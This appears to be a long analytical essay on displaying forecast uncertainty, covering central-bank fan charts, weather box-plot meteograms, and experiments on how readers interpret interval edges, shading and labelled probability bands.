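Under the Bank's rule, the probability outside a band always splits in the ratio of the two spreads, here 40 to 60. In the November 1997 fan, about 2.7% lay below the 90% band and 7.3% above it. The two bands in a matching pair also hold unequal probabilities. Wallis complained that the Bank reported none of these figures, so readers had no reason to suspect that nearly three-quarters of the 10% probability outside the band lay above it.

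Wallis also argued that the Bank's choices make sense only under an "all-or-nothing" loss function, a scoring rule that gives every miss the same penalty, whatever its size. The best single forecast is the mode under that rule, the median if the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the miss, and the mean if it grows with the square. The all-or-nothing rule suits few users of an inflation forecast, because hardly anyone is hurt as much by a miss of 0.2 points as by a miss of 3.

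The Bank's rule has two advantages. Every value inside a band is more likely than any value outside it, as dark shading naturally suggests, and the darkest band always contains the central projection. With equal tails, the darkest 10% band in the example starts at 2.13% and leaves out the most likely value. The Bank's darkest band leaves out the median and the mean instead, so either chart needs a sentence of explanation when the skew is large.

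Equal tails are the better choice for most readers. The outer edges of the two fans in the example are only about a tenth of a point apart, so the switch would hardly change how the chart looks. But readers would know, without needing the spreads, that 5% of the probability lies beyond each edge, and they could use that figure in a decision like the insurance purchase described earlier. In 2007, eight years after his original article, Wallis told a workshop at the Bank of Canada that neither he nor the Bank of England had changed their view.

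### The European Central Bank's symmetric bands

The dispute about tails does not arise if the fan is always symmetric. Until the pandemic, the European Central Bank drew a single range around its staff projections, with a width of twice the average absolute error of past projections. The Bank of England had abandoned nearly the same design in 1996. After publishing alternative scenarios instead for several years, the ECB (2023) went back to using past errors in its March staff projections, this time to draw three nested bands of 30%, 60% and 90%.

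To construct the bands, ECB staff collect the gaps between projections and outcomes since the end of 1998, remove outliers, average the absolute errors at each horizon and assume a normal distribution. The bands then reach about 0.5, 1.05 and 2.1 average errors either side of the projection. The new 60% band is therefore nearly the same as the old single range. The main change is that readers can now see how much lies beyond it.

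The ECB describes its view of the balance of risks in its Monetary Policy Statement. The Bank of England has also put its view into words since it ended judgemental skew in 2025, as Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*. A purely historical fan is easier to check, because readers don't need to know how a committee chose a skew of 0.3 points. But someone who sees only the chart will assume that the risks are balanced, even when the bank has written that they aren't.

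Past errors may not be symmetric either, especially for growth. An OECD working paper, *Calibrating GDP fan charts using probit models*, argues that forecasters are generally poor at predicting downturns, so their errors include some very large misses on one side. It criticises Sweden's central bank, whose fan also assumed normal errors, for ignoring this, and the same criticism applies to the ECB's growth fan. The paper also found the Bank of England's committee too timid in turning risks into skew, and suggests that adding skew to a fan that already looked wide may have seemed embarrassing. It proposes basing the skew on a statistical model of the chance of a downturn.

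Removing outliers also changes what the 90% means. The ECB says its probabilities apply if average past shocks happen again, excluding exceptional events. Suppose exceptional events affect one outcome in ten and always push it outside the band. A band that holds 90% of ordinary outcomes would then hold 81% of all outcomes. The ECB published its new fan on 16 March 2023, when financial markets were under stress, and warned that the bands did not reflect the extra uncertainty.

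### What the forecaster takes as given

Every fan chart depends on assumptions about things the forecaster does not try to predict. For its early fan charts, the Bank of England assumed that UK interest rates would not change. Later it also drew fan charts using the path of rates that financial markets expected. The Bank's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) judged the market version the more plausible one to test against outcomes.

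By 2024 the main forecast used the market path for interest rates, announced plans for tax and spending, and futures prices for oil and gas. It assumed the exchange rate would follow a path halfway between its current level and the path implied by differences in interest rates between countries. Bernanke stresses that the committee doesn't necessarily consider these paths the most likely, so its forecast may not be its best guess of what will happen.

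A fan chart that assumes constant interest rates can seem to predict that the central bank will miss its inflation target. Suppose the fan is centred on 3% inflation in two years, when the target is 2%. The committee can be expected to raise rates, and inflation will then probably be lower than the fan suggests. The chart is still useful because it shows what would happen without the rise. The assumption matters less at shorter horizons. Wallis treats the Bank's one-year-ahead fans, but not its two-year-ahead fans, as ordinary forecasts because inflation responds slowly to interest rates.

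Energy prices can move a forecast just as much. In the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the committee expected UK inflation to rise from 3.5% in September to around 5% by the middle of 2027, with global energy prices still climbing. For a reader who expects energy prices to fall, shifting the whole fan down makes more sense than picking a value from its lower half.

The width of a fan is harder to interpret than its centre. The spread of the Bank's fan started from past forecast errors, some of which arose because interest rates, oil prices or exchange rates had departed from their assumed paths. Britton and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the fan did not reflect any uncertainty about UK interest rates. The ECB is more open, listing conditioning assumptions among the sources of uncertainty and calling past errors a "catch-all proxy" for all of them. A fan built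 this way is centred on what would happen if the assumptions held, but its width partly reflects how often such assumptions have failed.

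## When does a box plot at each date work better than a band?

A box plot avoids the dispute over unequal tails because its box always runs from the lower quartile (the 25% quantile) to the upper quartile (the 75% quantile). In the inflation example, the box at four quarters runs from 1.33% to 2.67%. If the whiskers, the lines extending from the box, stop at the 5% and 95% quantiles, they end at 0.36% and 3.64%, the same limits as the 90% band.

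The median divides the box into two halves that each hold 25% of the probability, so a longer half means the probability is more spread out there. The skewed forecast in the Bank of England example, with a mode of 2% and spreads of 0.8 and 1.2 points, has a box from 1.61% to 2.97%, with a line at the median of 2.25% but no mark at the mode, the most likely value. The upper half of the box is 0.72 points long and the lower half is 0.64. The skew is easier to see in the whiskers, which extend 1.11 points above the box to the 95% quantile and 0.84 points below it to the 5% quantile.

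### Where the whiskers stop

The statistician John Tukey designed box plots for exploring data rather than forecasting, and popularised them in the 1970s. Under his best-known rule, each whisker ends at the farthest observation within 1.5 box lengths of the box, and any observation beyond that is shown as a dot. Other charts end the whiskers at fixed percentiles or at the highest and lowest values. The table applies these rules to the inflation forecast at four quarters. A normal distribution has no highest or lowest value, so the full-range rows give the average result for 20 or 100 simulated outcomes.

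| Whisker rule | Whisker ends | Chance of an outcome beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 0.72% and 3.28% | 20% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.36% and 3.64% | 10% |
| Full range of 20 simulations | 0.13% and 3.87% | 9.5% |
| Full range of 100 simulations | −0.51% and 4.51% | 2% |
| Tukey's 1.5 box lengths | −0.70% and 4.70% | 0.7% |

The top whisker could therefore end anywhere from 3.3% to 4.7% for the same forecast. Without a label, a reader can't tell whether inflation has a 10% chance of passing the whisker or almost none. Whiskers on weather charts usually reach the highest and lowest values but sometimes stop at the 10th and 90th percentiles, according to *Box and Whisker EPSgrams*, a training guide from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research. TheWeatherOutlook's *Ensemble dashboard*, a British forecast page, lets readers switch between the two.

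Fixed percentiles are the best rule for placing the whiskers on a forecast box plot because they mean the same thing on every chart. The probability beyond a Tukey whisker depends on the shape of the distribution. The probability above the upper whisker is 0.35% for a normal distribution and 4.8% for an exponential one. Rainfall distributions often resemble the exponential, with a peak at zero and a long upper tail.

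Whiskers that show the full range depend on the number of simulations. COSMO, a European weather-modelling consortium, draws them from 20 runs of its model, while the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has 100 runs for its forecasts several weeks ahead. A new set of ECMWF maps measures spread from the 10% to the 90% quantile, partly because more extreme values are less reliable when they come from a limited number of runs (Hewson, 2025, *Getting the most out of ECMWF sub-seasonal forecasts*).

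### Weather forecasts for a single day

ECMWF has used box plots since around 2000. Its ensemble forecasts, which it began producing daily in May 1994, consist of many runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions. *Past and future of the probabilistic meteograms* (Grazzini and Sahin, 2025) describes how ECMWF at first drew each run as a line and faxed the charts to its member states. The lines worked for temperature, but rainfall amounts were hard to read from them.

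ECMWF's ensemble meteogram shows the forecast for one place as a row of box plots. The University of Oslo's *The EPS meteogram* reproduces an early example for Turku, Finland, from February 2001, with a box for the middle half of the runs and spikes for the full range. The current version, described in ECMWF's *Meteograms*, adds narrower boxes that reach the 10% and 90% quantiles, so each date has seven numbers. The ten-day chart has a set of boxes every six hours, and the fifteen-day chart has one for each calendar day. Grazzini and Sahin count more than 60 types of meteogram and over 250,000 requests a day, but these figures don't measure whether people read the charts correctly.

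Separate boxes suit someone planning for a single day, who can find the date and read its values off the axis. In an exercise from UCAR's guide, the top of the box for a 12-hour period in Richmond, Virginia, is at 5 millimetres of rain, so the chance of more than that is 25%. Suppose more than 5 millimetres would ruin £1,000 of a builder's fresh concrete, and a cover costs £200 to hire. Hiring the cover is worthwhile if the chance of that much rain is above 20%, so the builder should hire it.

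A band can show the same quantile as a box plot, but the reader has to pick the right point along a continuous edge. UCAR's *Shaded Percentile EPSgrams* gives the example of a temperature forecast for Toronto in which each value belongs to a three-hour period. A reader who takes the median from either end of the period instead of the middle gets a different temperature, because the line slopes. For rainfall, a band also joins totals from separate periods, as if there were a total for each moment in between.

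Each box has to cover the period the reader cares about. Suppose every run predicts 8 millimetres of rain over two days, all of it in one six-hour period, but the runs are evenly divided over which of the eight periods it will be. Seven-eighths of the runs are dry in any one period, so the median and both quartiles are zero throughout. Someone who looked only at the medians would expect two dry days. ECMWF warns of this mistake and of the opposite one, which is to see some chance of rain in every period and expect continuous rain. Adding up the medians doesn't help, because the total here is also zero. A builder who needs a dry day would do better with the chart of daily totals.

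### What students looked at

Mulder, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study*, compared box plots with fan plots and with ensemble plots, which draw each forecast run as a line. They recorded where 65 undergraduates at the University of Reading looked. The students had to choose a ship to carry goods across an icy strait in 72 hours' time. A small ship cost £1,000 but could only break ice up to 1 metre thick, and thicker ice would add £8,000 in spoiled cargo. A large ship cost £5,000 and could break thicker ice.

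Each student saw 21 forecasts showing a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of ice thicker than 1 metre. Each forecast appeared as a median line alone or as one of the three uncertainty displays, with or without a median line. For each forecast, students chose a ship, rated their confidence and gave their best guess of the thickness, along with the maximum and minimum possible. The researchers paid them to take part but offered no reward for good answers.

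The box plot's whiskers and the fan plot's edges both stopped at the 10% and 90% quantiles, and a key on each chart explained this. The maximum possible thickness should therefore be above the top whisker or edge. With box plots, students put it too low at all three risk levels, between the top of the box and the end of the whisker. With fan plots, they put it above the edge at 30% risk, but at 50% and 70% their answers did not differ significantly from the edge. Mulder and colleagues conclude that students largely read the fan plot's extremes correctly. This overstates the result, because at two of the three risk levels the students seem to have taken the 90% quantile for the maximum.

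Students may have misread the whiskers because they paid little attention to the key. When they first saw a box plot, they spent 7.8% of their time on the key, compared with 17.4% for a fan plot, and took 7.0 seconds to first look at it, compared with 3.6 seconds. Perhaps they thought they already knew what the whiskers meant. They looked at the ensemble plot's key even less but still read that chart's maximum fairly accurately, probably because the chart needs less explanation.

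An earlier survey with the same forecasts complicates the case against box plots. *Designing environmental uncertainty information for experts and non-experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 79 academics and forecasters and 59 other people, using only the charts without median lines. The average gap between the maximum and minimum that people gave was about 1.76 metres for box plots and 1.66 for fan plots, so they saw slightly more uncertainty in the boxes. This may not conflict with the eye-tracking study, because the gap also depends on the minimum, which that study left out of its analysis, and more than half of the survey's respondents were experts. The type of chart made no significant difference to which ship people chose, even though the ensemble plot let them count how many of its ten lines were above 1 metre.

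A median line had clearer effects in the eye-tracking study, drawing students' eyes towards the centre of the forecast and moving their best guesses closer to the median. With the line, they chose a ship and made a best guess faster, but took longer to give a maximum. Mulder and colleagues advise leaving the line out when extremes matter. The eye-tracked students gave similar maximums with and without it, so this advice rests partly on the earlier survey, in which non-experts gave lower maximums when the line was present.

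### Differences between subjects

The second part of *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study* (Williams, Mulder and colleagues, 2023) tested whether students' training made a difference. It divided the same students into 22 from meteorology, 22 from psychology and 21 from graphic communication. It found no difference in where the three groups looked. All three looked longer at box plots and fan plots than at ensemble plots. The table gives the share of ship choices that the researchers counted as correct.

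| Chance of ice over 1 metre | Meteorology | Psychology | Graphic communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 66.2% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 87% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| 70% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 94.6% |

The groups differed significantly only at 50% risk, where meteorology students did better than psychology students. But neither ship is the better choice at that risk, because both cost £5,000 on average. The small ship costs £1,000 and has a 50% chance of losing £8,000. Williams and colleagues counted the large ship as correct, so their result may only show that meteorology students were more cautious. The 2020 survey instead counted the small ship as correct at 50%, because it used a break-even risk of 56%. This inconsistency also casts doubt on the survey's finding that experts chose slightly better than non-experts. At 30% and 70% risk, where one ship was clearly cheaper on average, the students'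 subject made no detectable difference. The students had completed only one year of their degrees on average, so the study is weak evidence about working forecasters.

### Clutter, lost shape and training

Box plots work better than a band when readers look up a few separate dates, need the quartiles and already know how to read box plots. With many dates, the chart becomes crowded. Ten days of six-hourly boxes in four panels, for cloud, rain, wind and temperature, require 160 boxes showing 1,120 values. A forecaster can ignore most of them, but someone who wants to know whether uncertainty is growing would see that more easily in a band.

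Boxes also hide the shape of the distribution. Suppose a cold front will arrive either before or after midday. Half of the runs give midday temperatures around 10°C and the other half around 20°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C in each group. The box extends from 10°C to 20°C, and the median is 15°C, a temperature that almost no run predicts. A single wide bell curve centred on 15°C could have the same box. Whiskers drawn to the 10% and 90% quantiles would end at 5.5°C and 24.5°C for the bell curve, and at 9.2°C and 20.8°C for the two groups. An experienced reader might suspect two peaks from the short whiskers, but most people would not.

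Shaded percentile bands also hide separate groups of runs, as UCAR points out, so switching to a fan chart with the same quantiles doesn't solve the problem. Density shading would keep the two groups visible, as in the blowfly forecast. Grazzini and Sahin mention violin plots as a possible addition to ECMWF's charts. These outline the density at each date, so two peaks would appear as two bulges.

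Boxes and bands can also share a chart. ECMWF's meteograms for the weeks ahead draw the forecast as boxes over shaded bands that show the normal climate at that time of year. In an example from Hewson, the box for Catania in Sicily closely matches the climate band, so the forecast adds almost no information beyond what is normal for the season. At a point in the Atlantic, the box has the same centre as the band but is much narrower, so temperatures there will very probably be close to normal. Drawing one distribution as boxes and the other as bands is less confusing than overlapping two sets of shaded bands.

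Even with labelled whiskers, readers need some training. A tall box for cloud cover means that anything from clear to overcast is possible, but ECMWF's guide warns that people can mistake it for a forecast of overcast skies. When every run predicts a completely clear sky, the box disappears. A small box shows only that the runs agree, and they can all be wrong, yet Meteo.ad, an Andorran weather site, tells the public that a smaller box means a more accurate forecast.

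In 2016 ECMWF invited ideas for improving the meteogram. *The ECMWF forecast visualization challenge* (Subramanian, Juricke and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning entry, which lets people explore a forecast's detail gradually. A public forecast could do the same by showing a labelled 80% range for each day and adding the quartiles only when someone selects a date.

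## Do readers treat the edge of an interval as a real limit?

A reader who took an interval band literally would conclude that all the values inside it are equally likely and that none of the values outside it can happen. The main argument for fading the shading is that probability doesn't stop suddenly at the edge. In the inflation example, the upper edge of the 90% band at four quarters is 3.64%. The density falls by only 15% across that edge, from 0.111 at 3.6% inflation to 0.094 at 3.7%. Inside the band, the shade stays the same even though the density falls by 74% from the centre to the edge.

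The distribution is wider at longer horizons, so the density changes even less at the edge. Sixteen quarters ahead, the density falls by only 8% over the tenth of a point around the upper edge.

Believing that all values inside the band are equally likely does less harm than believing that inflation can't leave it. Four quarters ahead, a reader who believed both would put the chance of inflation between 1% and 3% at 61% instead of 68%, and the chance of inflation above 3% at 20% instead of 16%. These errors are modest, but the same reader would give inflation above 4% no chance, when it has a 2.3% chance. Suppose a firm would lose £200,000 if inflation sixteen quarters ahead came out above 5.5%, which has a 4% chance of happening. Insurance against that loss is worth about £8,000, but a manager who took the band's upper edge of 5.3% for a limit would pay nothing for it.

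### Sudden drops in confidence

Correll and Gleicher ran three online experiments with 240 people in North America. They compared bar charts with error bars, box plots, violin plots and gradient plots, which were solid across the 95% confidence interval and faded only beyond it. Each participant saw 36 charts of one type, showing estimates such as a candidate's share of the vote in a poll.

In the first experiment, 96 people saw an estimate and a red dot marking a possible outcome, and rated how likely that outcome was. With bar charts, they rated dots below the top of the bar as more likely than dots the same distance above it, as if the bar contained the lower dots. The other three displays did not produce this bias, even though one of them, the box plot, also has hard edges. The bias therefore seems to come from the solid bar rising from the axis, which forecast bands don't have.

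Another 96 people predicted which of two candidates would win an election. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was 5.21 with bar charts, 5.07 with gradient plots and 5.02 with both box plots and violin plots. Correll and Gleicher had expected box plots to cause overconfidence too, because a value is either inside the whiskers or outside them, but confidence was no higher with box plots than with gradient or violin plots. With all four displays, average confidence rose gradually as the evidence got stronger. These results are good evidence against using bar charts, but they give only weak support for avoiding hard edges. Correll and Gleicher still recommend gradient or violin plots over error bars, though they found no clear reason to prefer one of the two.

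Researchers trained in statistics seem to react to the edge of an interval. Helske and colleagues asked 113 of them how confident they were that an invented drug increased body weight. The questions varied in p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, in which case the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Raising the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 moves the interval's edge across zero, although the interval shifts by less than a twentieth of its width.

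This small shift lowered confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.29 with an ordinary interval and by 0.15 with a gradient or violin plot. Even the smaller drop looks too large, because a Bayesian who started with no opinion about the drug would think a positive effect 98% likely at a p-value of 0.04 and 97% likely at 0.06. The gradient and violin plots both kept a visible boundary at 95%. A fade without that boundary might have done better, but the experiment did not test one.

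Confidence also fell sharply when researchers read the results as text with a p-value, though somewhat less than with the ordinary interval, so the chart was not the only cause of the drop. The drops were largest among specialists in statistics and machine learning, who had probably learned the 0.05 rule best. Forecast readers have no such rule for the edge of a 90% band, so they may react less strongly.

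In a second experiment, 37 researchers compared the intervals of a treatment group and a placebo group. Helske and colleagues found no clear sudden drop in confidence with any display. One display was a violin plot shaded in steps, the closest design to a fan chart. Average confidence fell by 0.06 with the steps, 0.07 with the ordinary interval and 0.01 with the smooth fades. The steps may have brought back some of the effect of a hard edge, but a few people with very large drops account for much of the average drop with the steps. The stepped version was the most popular, and some participants said the steps helped them read it.

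### Soft borders on maps

Map readers also treat places on either side of a hard border as more different than they are. In *Effect of Geospatial Uncertainty Borderization on Users' Heuristic Reasoning*, Libertini, Chuprikova and Meng (2021) showed 61 people maps of air pollution in north-west Italy and asked them to rate the desirability of homes from 1 to 10. The homes were in the same places on every map, but the border of the high-pollution zone changed. The table gives the average ratings for the two homes nearest the border.

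| Border of the high-pollution zone | Home outside | Home inside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard edge | 6.00 | 1.94 | 4.06 |
| One faded edge | 5.00 | 3.09 | 1.91 |
| Three shades in steps | 6.07 | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| Continuous fade across the map | 6.07 | 4.10 | 1.97 |

Fading the single edge halved the gap between the two homes' ratings. The gap on the stepped map was much closer to the gap on the hard-edged map, so readers may also treat the edges in a fan chart with only a few bands as real limits. But only about 30 people rated each map, and the colour showed the amount of pollution rather than a probability. The faded maps also gave people more information about pollution near the border, so a smaller gap was partly a sensible response. A second set of maps, of avalanche risk, produced few significant differences.

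A fade can make the same uncertainty look smaller than a hard-edged circle does. *Where Are You*, by Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues, compared two displays of a phone's estimated location, one a circle whose edge marked the 95% limit and the other a spot that faded outwards with the probability density. When 31 people compared sizes, a fade needed a standard deviation of about 87 pixels to look as big as a circle drawn for a standard deviation of 65. The circle's edge was two standard deviations from its centre, or 130 pixels, which is 1.5 standard deviations of the matching fade. If forecast bands work the same way, a fade would look about as wide as an 87% interval band, well short of the 97% implied by the 10% visibility cutoff used earlier.

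After matching the apparent sizes of the circles and fades, Hegarty and colleagues tested 85 students who saw only one type of display and then 52 who saw both. The students imagined standing with a friend while their two phones showed different locations, and clicked on the map where they thought they were. Nearly half chose a point between the two estimates but closer to the more certain one, and about a quarter chose the midpoint. They used the same strategies with circles as with fades.

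The display did affect how consistent the answers were. When the students who saw both displays combined two estimates, their clicks varied by 22.7 pixels with fades and 13.1 with circles, on a map 800 pixels wide. With only one estimate, they varied by 8.9 pixels with fades and 13.7 with circles. A fade has a dark centre that is easy to find, but its size is hard to judge. An inflation forecast with faded edges should similarly help people find the most likely value but make it harder to tell whether this quarter's forecast is more uncertain than the last.

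Most students put themselves at the centre of a single circle, even though its shading was uniform. Hegarty and colleagues take this as a sign that people understand uncertainty intuitively, but it doesn't show that the students thought the centre was more likely than the edge. The centre is also the safest guess if every point in the circle is equally likely.

### What readers imagine inside the band

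Asking people for probabilities gives better evidence about the distribution they imagine. In *The Perception of Visual Uncertainty Representation by Non-Experts* (2014), Tak, Toet and van Erp showed 140 non-experts the uncertain position of a boundary between two layers of earth. Participants used one of seven displays to rate the probability that the boundary passed through a given point. With all seven, most people's answers resembled a normal distribution, highest at the centre and falling away on both sides. So most readers don't need a fade to see that the middle of a band is more likely than its edges.

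The same researchers, Tak, Toet and Van Erp, then tested weather forecasts in *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* (2015). They asked people to estimate the chance that the temperature would exceed a given value. The charts showed seven days of temperatures with a range that widened over time, but did not explain what the range meant. The estimates again resembled a normal distribution, but the type of display affected them, especially for temperatures outside the range. Treating the edge as a limit does the most harm there, so the results only partly weaken the case against hard edges.

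Toet, Tak and van Erp (2016), in *Visualizing uncertainty*, found that people with low numeracy (skill with numbers) imagined a flatter distribution than more numerate people did, in which values near the edge were almost as likely as those in the middle. These readers also had a stronger tendency to overestimate the chance of high temperatures. A fade might help them most, since the shading would show that the edges are less likely, but the displays tested did not remove the difference between the groups.

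People also judged the same relative position differently in narrow and wide ranges. This is a problem for any forecast whose range widens over time. In the inflation example, the upper edge of the 90% band is 1.6 points above the centre at four quarters and 3.3 points above it at sixteen. The chance of exceeding the edge is 5% at both dates, but readers who focus on the absolute distance may think the chances differ.

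Toet and colleagues suggest blurred or dashed borders for hurricane maps, because people gave values far from the centre a higher probability when the borders were soft. Such borders would help readers who think that nothing can happen outside the marked area. But Toet and colleagues also warn that people already imagine distributions that are too wide, and that a soft border would make this worse. The charts in these experiments had no real data behind them, so there was no correct probability to compare the answers with. A later study, *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, used forecasts of children's growth based on real measurements. It found that people substantially overestimated probabilities when displays summarised the possible outcomes as a range. Softening the edge could add to that overestimation, even if it corrected the belief that nothing can happen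 outside the range.

### Mistaking a range for a daily high and low

Some readers don't realise that a range shows uncertainty. Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli, psychologists who study weather forecasts, call this the deterministic construal error. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), they describe an experiment with separate forecasts for the daytime high and the night-time low. Each forecast showed a single best estimate in the middle of a bracket marking the 80% prediction interval. A prominent key explained every number, but 36% of participants still thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the night-time low.

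Joslyn and Savelli then tried to fix the chart by replacing the solid bracket with broken lines, and then with a bar whose ends were blurred and transparent. They also moved the key inside the forecast and added a line connecting the actual high and low. The error rate stayed about the same each time. People made the mistake even when the forecast gave only the best estimate and a plus-or-minus figure, which meant they had to calculate the ends of the interval themselves. When the researchers removed the picture and wrote the forecast as text, 94% of people identified the high and low correctly.

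Fading therefore doesn't prevent this error, and shading can cause another form of it. Joslyn and Savelli cite a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues in which professional weather forecasters read a map of the probability of rain. A third of them thought deeper colour meant more rain rather than a greater chance of rain. Someone looking at a shaded inflation forecast could similarly mistake the darkest area for the period of highest inflation.

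### Mistaking a widening cone for a growing storm

The best-known case is the "cone of uncertainty", which the US National Hurricane Center draws around a storm's predicted track. The cone is meant to contain the path of the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Like the band around an inflation forecast, it widens along the track because the forecast becomes less certain. According to Scientific American, many people mistake the width of the cone for the size of the future storm.

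In a 2016 experiment that Joslyn and Savelli review, Ruginski and colleagues compared the cone with a single track, modified cones and a set of possible tracks. People expected damage to increase over time when they saw displays that showed uncertainty, but not when they saw the single track. Padilla and colleagues later asked people to judge the damage to offshore oil rigs from a cone or a set of tracks, a task illustrated in *Decision making with visualizations*. The Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia* reports that people were more likely to read the cone as the storm's size. Separate tracks reduced this mistake but introduced others.

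People also wrongly think that places outside the cone are safe. The centre of the storm leaves the cone about a third of the time, and even when it stays inside, the storm can be wide enough to cause damage beyond the border. Libertini and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged points outside the cone completely safe.

A faded border would probably weaken the belief that places outside the cone are safe. Libertini and colleagues report that in Ruginski's experiment, a fuzzy border seemed to make people less likely to treat the inside and outside of the cone as separate categories. It probably wouldn't correct the belief that the storm is growing, because a fuzzy cone still widens along the track. It may even look more like a storm, since clouds have soft edges. Redesigning the cone has proved difficult. In *Beautiful Visualizations Slain by Ugly Facts*, Millet, Cairo and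 colleagues (2020) studied common misconceptions about the cone and produced two alternatives that they expected people to understand better, but the results were mixed.

### From single estimates to forecasts over time

Forecast readers sometimes treat the edge of an interval as a limit, as some did with the Bank of England's old interval band and with the fan plots in the eye-tracking study. Both cases involve forecasts over time, so they are more relevant to an inflation chart than the experiments on polls and invented drugs. But neither includes a comparison between a hard edge and a smooth fade.

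Experiments on single estimates are more useful for judging how people read one date on a chart than how they read the whole shape. A static error bar doesn't widen, so testing one can't show whether people mistake growing uncertainty for a growing quantity. With an inflation forecast, they might think that inflation itself will swing more widely in later years. They could also take the 90% band at four quarters for the lowest and highest inflation expected during the year, as people did with daily temperatures. The hurricane and temperature studies make these mistakes plausible, but people may be less prone to them with inflation, which has no physical size or familiar daily cycle.

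Laboratory tests may also overstate how well readers understand these charts. Joslyn and Savelli point out that most studies tell participants that a chart shows uncertainty before asking about it, which prevents the deterministic construal error. Someone who sees a fan chart in a newspaper may not be told this. A better test would first ask people what the shaded area means, then ask for the chance of an outcome just inside and just outside its edge.

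So far, fading bands seem to help only a little with long-range forecasts. *Visual communication of uncertain pension outcomes*, by Van Weelden, Jongenelen and colleagues, compared a gradient display with a set of possible paths and with the navigation image used in standard Dutch pension overviews. The three differed only slightly in how well they conveyed that the outcome was uncertain.

Chart makers who don't want readers to see the edge as a limit should therefore not rely on fading alone. For a single date, plain text can replace the chart, and it worked far better than any of the temperature graphics. Text for sixteen quarters would be hard to follow, so a long forecast still needs a picture. Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people ignore the key once they think they know what the picture means. A central bank could try titling the chart "Inflation has a 1 in 10 chance of ending up outside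 the shaded area", since people may read the title before they look at the band.

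## Can readers recover probabilities from shading?

Estimating the probability of a range from density shading takes several steps. The shade at each value shows the density there, so the probability of a range is the ink inside it as a share of all the ink at that date. To estimate that share, a reader has to multiply the average darkness of the range by its width, then divide by the same product for the whole strip, which few people will do. In the inflation example, the chance of inflation above 5% sixteen quarters ahead is 6.7%. Under date-by-date scaling, the shade at 5% is 32% as dark as the centre, so a reader who took darkness for probability would be far off.

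Probabilities are easier to read from a fan chart with labelled bands, because the reader can find the nearest edge and use its label. Most experiments on fan charts test the shading and the labels together, so it is hard to tell which helped.

### Six formats for an inflation forecast

The first part of the staff study by McMahon and colleagues compared six formats. The participants were 300 members of the public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, central bank staff and financial journalists whom the researchers knew or contacted personally. Each participant answered questions about five forecasts for invented economies and could earn up to £2.10 for correct answers, on top of a £3 fee.

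The fan chart had 70% and 90% bands. The single range showed only a 99% interval, and the box plot had a 50% box with 99% whiskers. The "speedometer" had a separate dial for each forecast period, with a needle at the most likely value and probabilities printed beside coloured ranges. The other two formats, a point forecast and a plot of nine forecasters' predictions, showed no probabilities. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers for the four formats with probabilities.

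| Format | Most likely value (public) | Chance of a range (public) | Chance of a range (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | 79% | 50% | 80% |
| Speedometer | 86% | 42% | 65% |
| Box plot | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Single range | 81% | 17% | 6% |

About 80% of the participants from the public found the most likely value in every format, and no format differed significantly from the point forecast. The formats differed much more when people had to say how likely inflation was to fall between two given values. Participants chose from brackets such as 50–74%, or answered that they couldn't tell or didn't know. Half of those from the public chose the right answer with the fan chart, compared with about one in six with the single range.

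The fan chart's lead over the box plot and speedometer is less certain, because it was only 8 percentage points. Between 138 and 164 people saw each format, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 11 points between groups of that size. The gap between the fan chart and the single range is far too large to be due to chance.

Experts did worse than the public with both the box plot and the single range, although they did better on nearly everything else, which suggests a problem with the question. The correct bracket differed between formats. For the single range, the researchers classed a second answer as "understandable" but gave it no credit. A low score may therefore partly reflect cautious answers from people who noticed that the chart didn't give enough information.

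The scoring also inflates the fan chart's advantage over the point forecast, which McMahon and colleagues put at 50 points. In their text, they treat "cannot tell" as the right answer for a point forecast, and nearly all the experts gave it, yet in their analysis the point forecast scores about zero for both groups. More than three-quarters of the public named a specific probability instead, so giving the rest credit would still leave the fan chart at least 25 points ahead.

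Readers were as accurate overall with the speedometer as with the fan chart, or slightly more so. McMahon and colleagues averaged the score for the most likely value with the scores on three questions about uncertainty. With equal weight on the two parts, the public scored 0.73 with the speedometer and 0.71 with the fan chart. But the public found the speedometer harder to understand, rating it 3.3 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for the fan chart. Experts rated the speedometer 3.4 and the fan chart 5.8. These ratings are a reasonable argument for the fan chart, because readers may skip a chart they dislike, though some of the experts probably had years of practice with fan charts.

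The fan chart didn't help the public see that the inflation forecast was uncertain. When asked whether inflation would "definitely" or "most likely" rise, fall or stay the same, about 68% of the public correctly chose a "most likely" answer with the fan chart, compared with 70% with the point forecast.

### Labelled levels or shading?

The formats labelled different numbers of probability levels and placed them differently, which alone could produce large differences in accuracy. Suppose a reader ignores the shading and assumes that probability is spread evenly between neighbouring labelled edges. The table shows what this reader would conclude about the inflation example from the levels used in the study.

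| Labelled levels | Inflation between 1% and 3%, four quarters ahead | Inflation above 5%, sixteen quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% (fan chart) | 68% | 7% |
| 50% and 99% (box plot) | 58% | 14% |
| 99% only (single range) | 38% | 21% |
| True probability | 68% | 6.7% |

With the fan chart's labels, this reader gets both answers almost exactly right without looking at the shading. With the 99% range, they would nearly halve the first probability and triple the second. A single 70% range would have made the first question easy. The staff study therefore shows that extra labelled levels are useful, but it can't show that shading is useful, because it didn't test a fan chart without labels or a range with two pairs of labelled lines.

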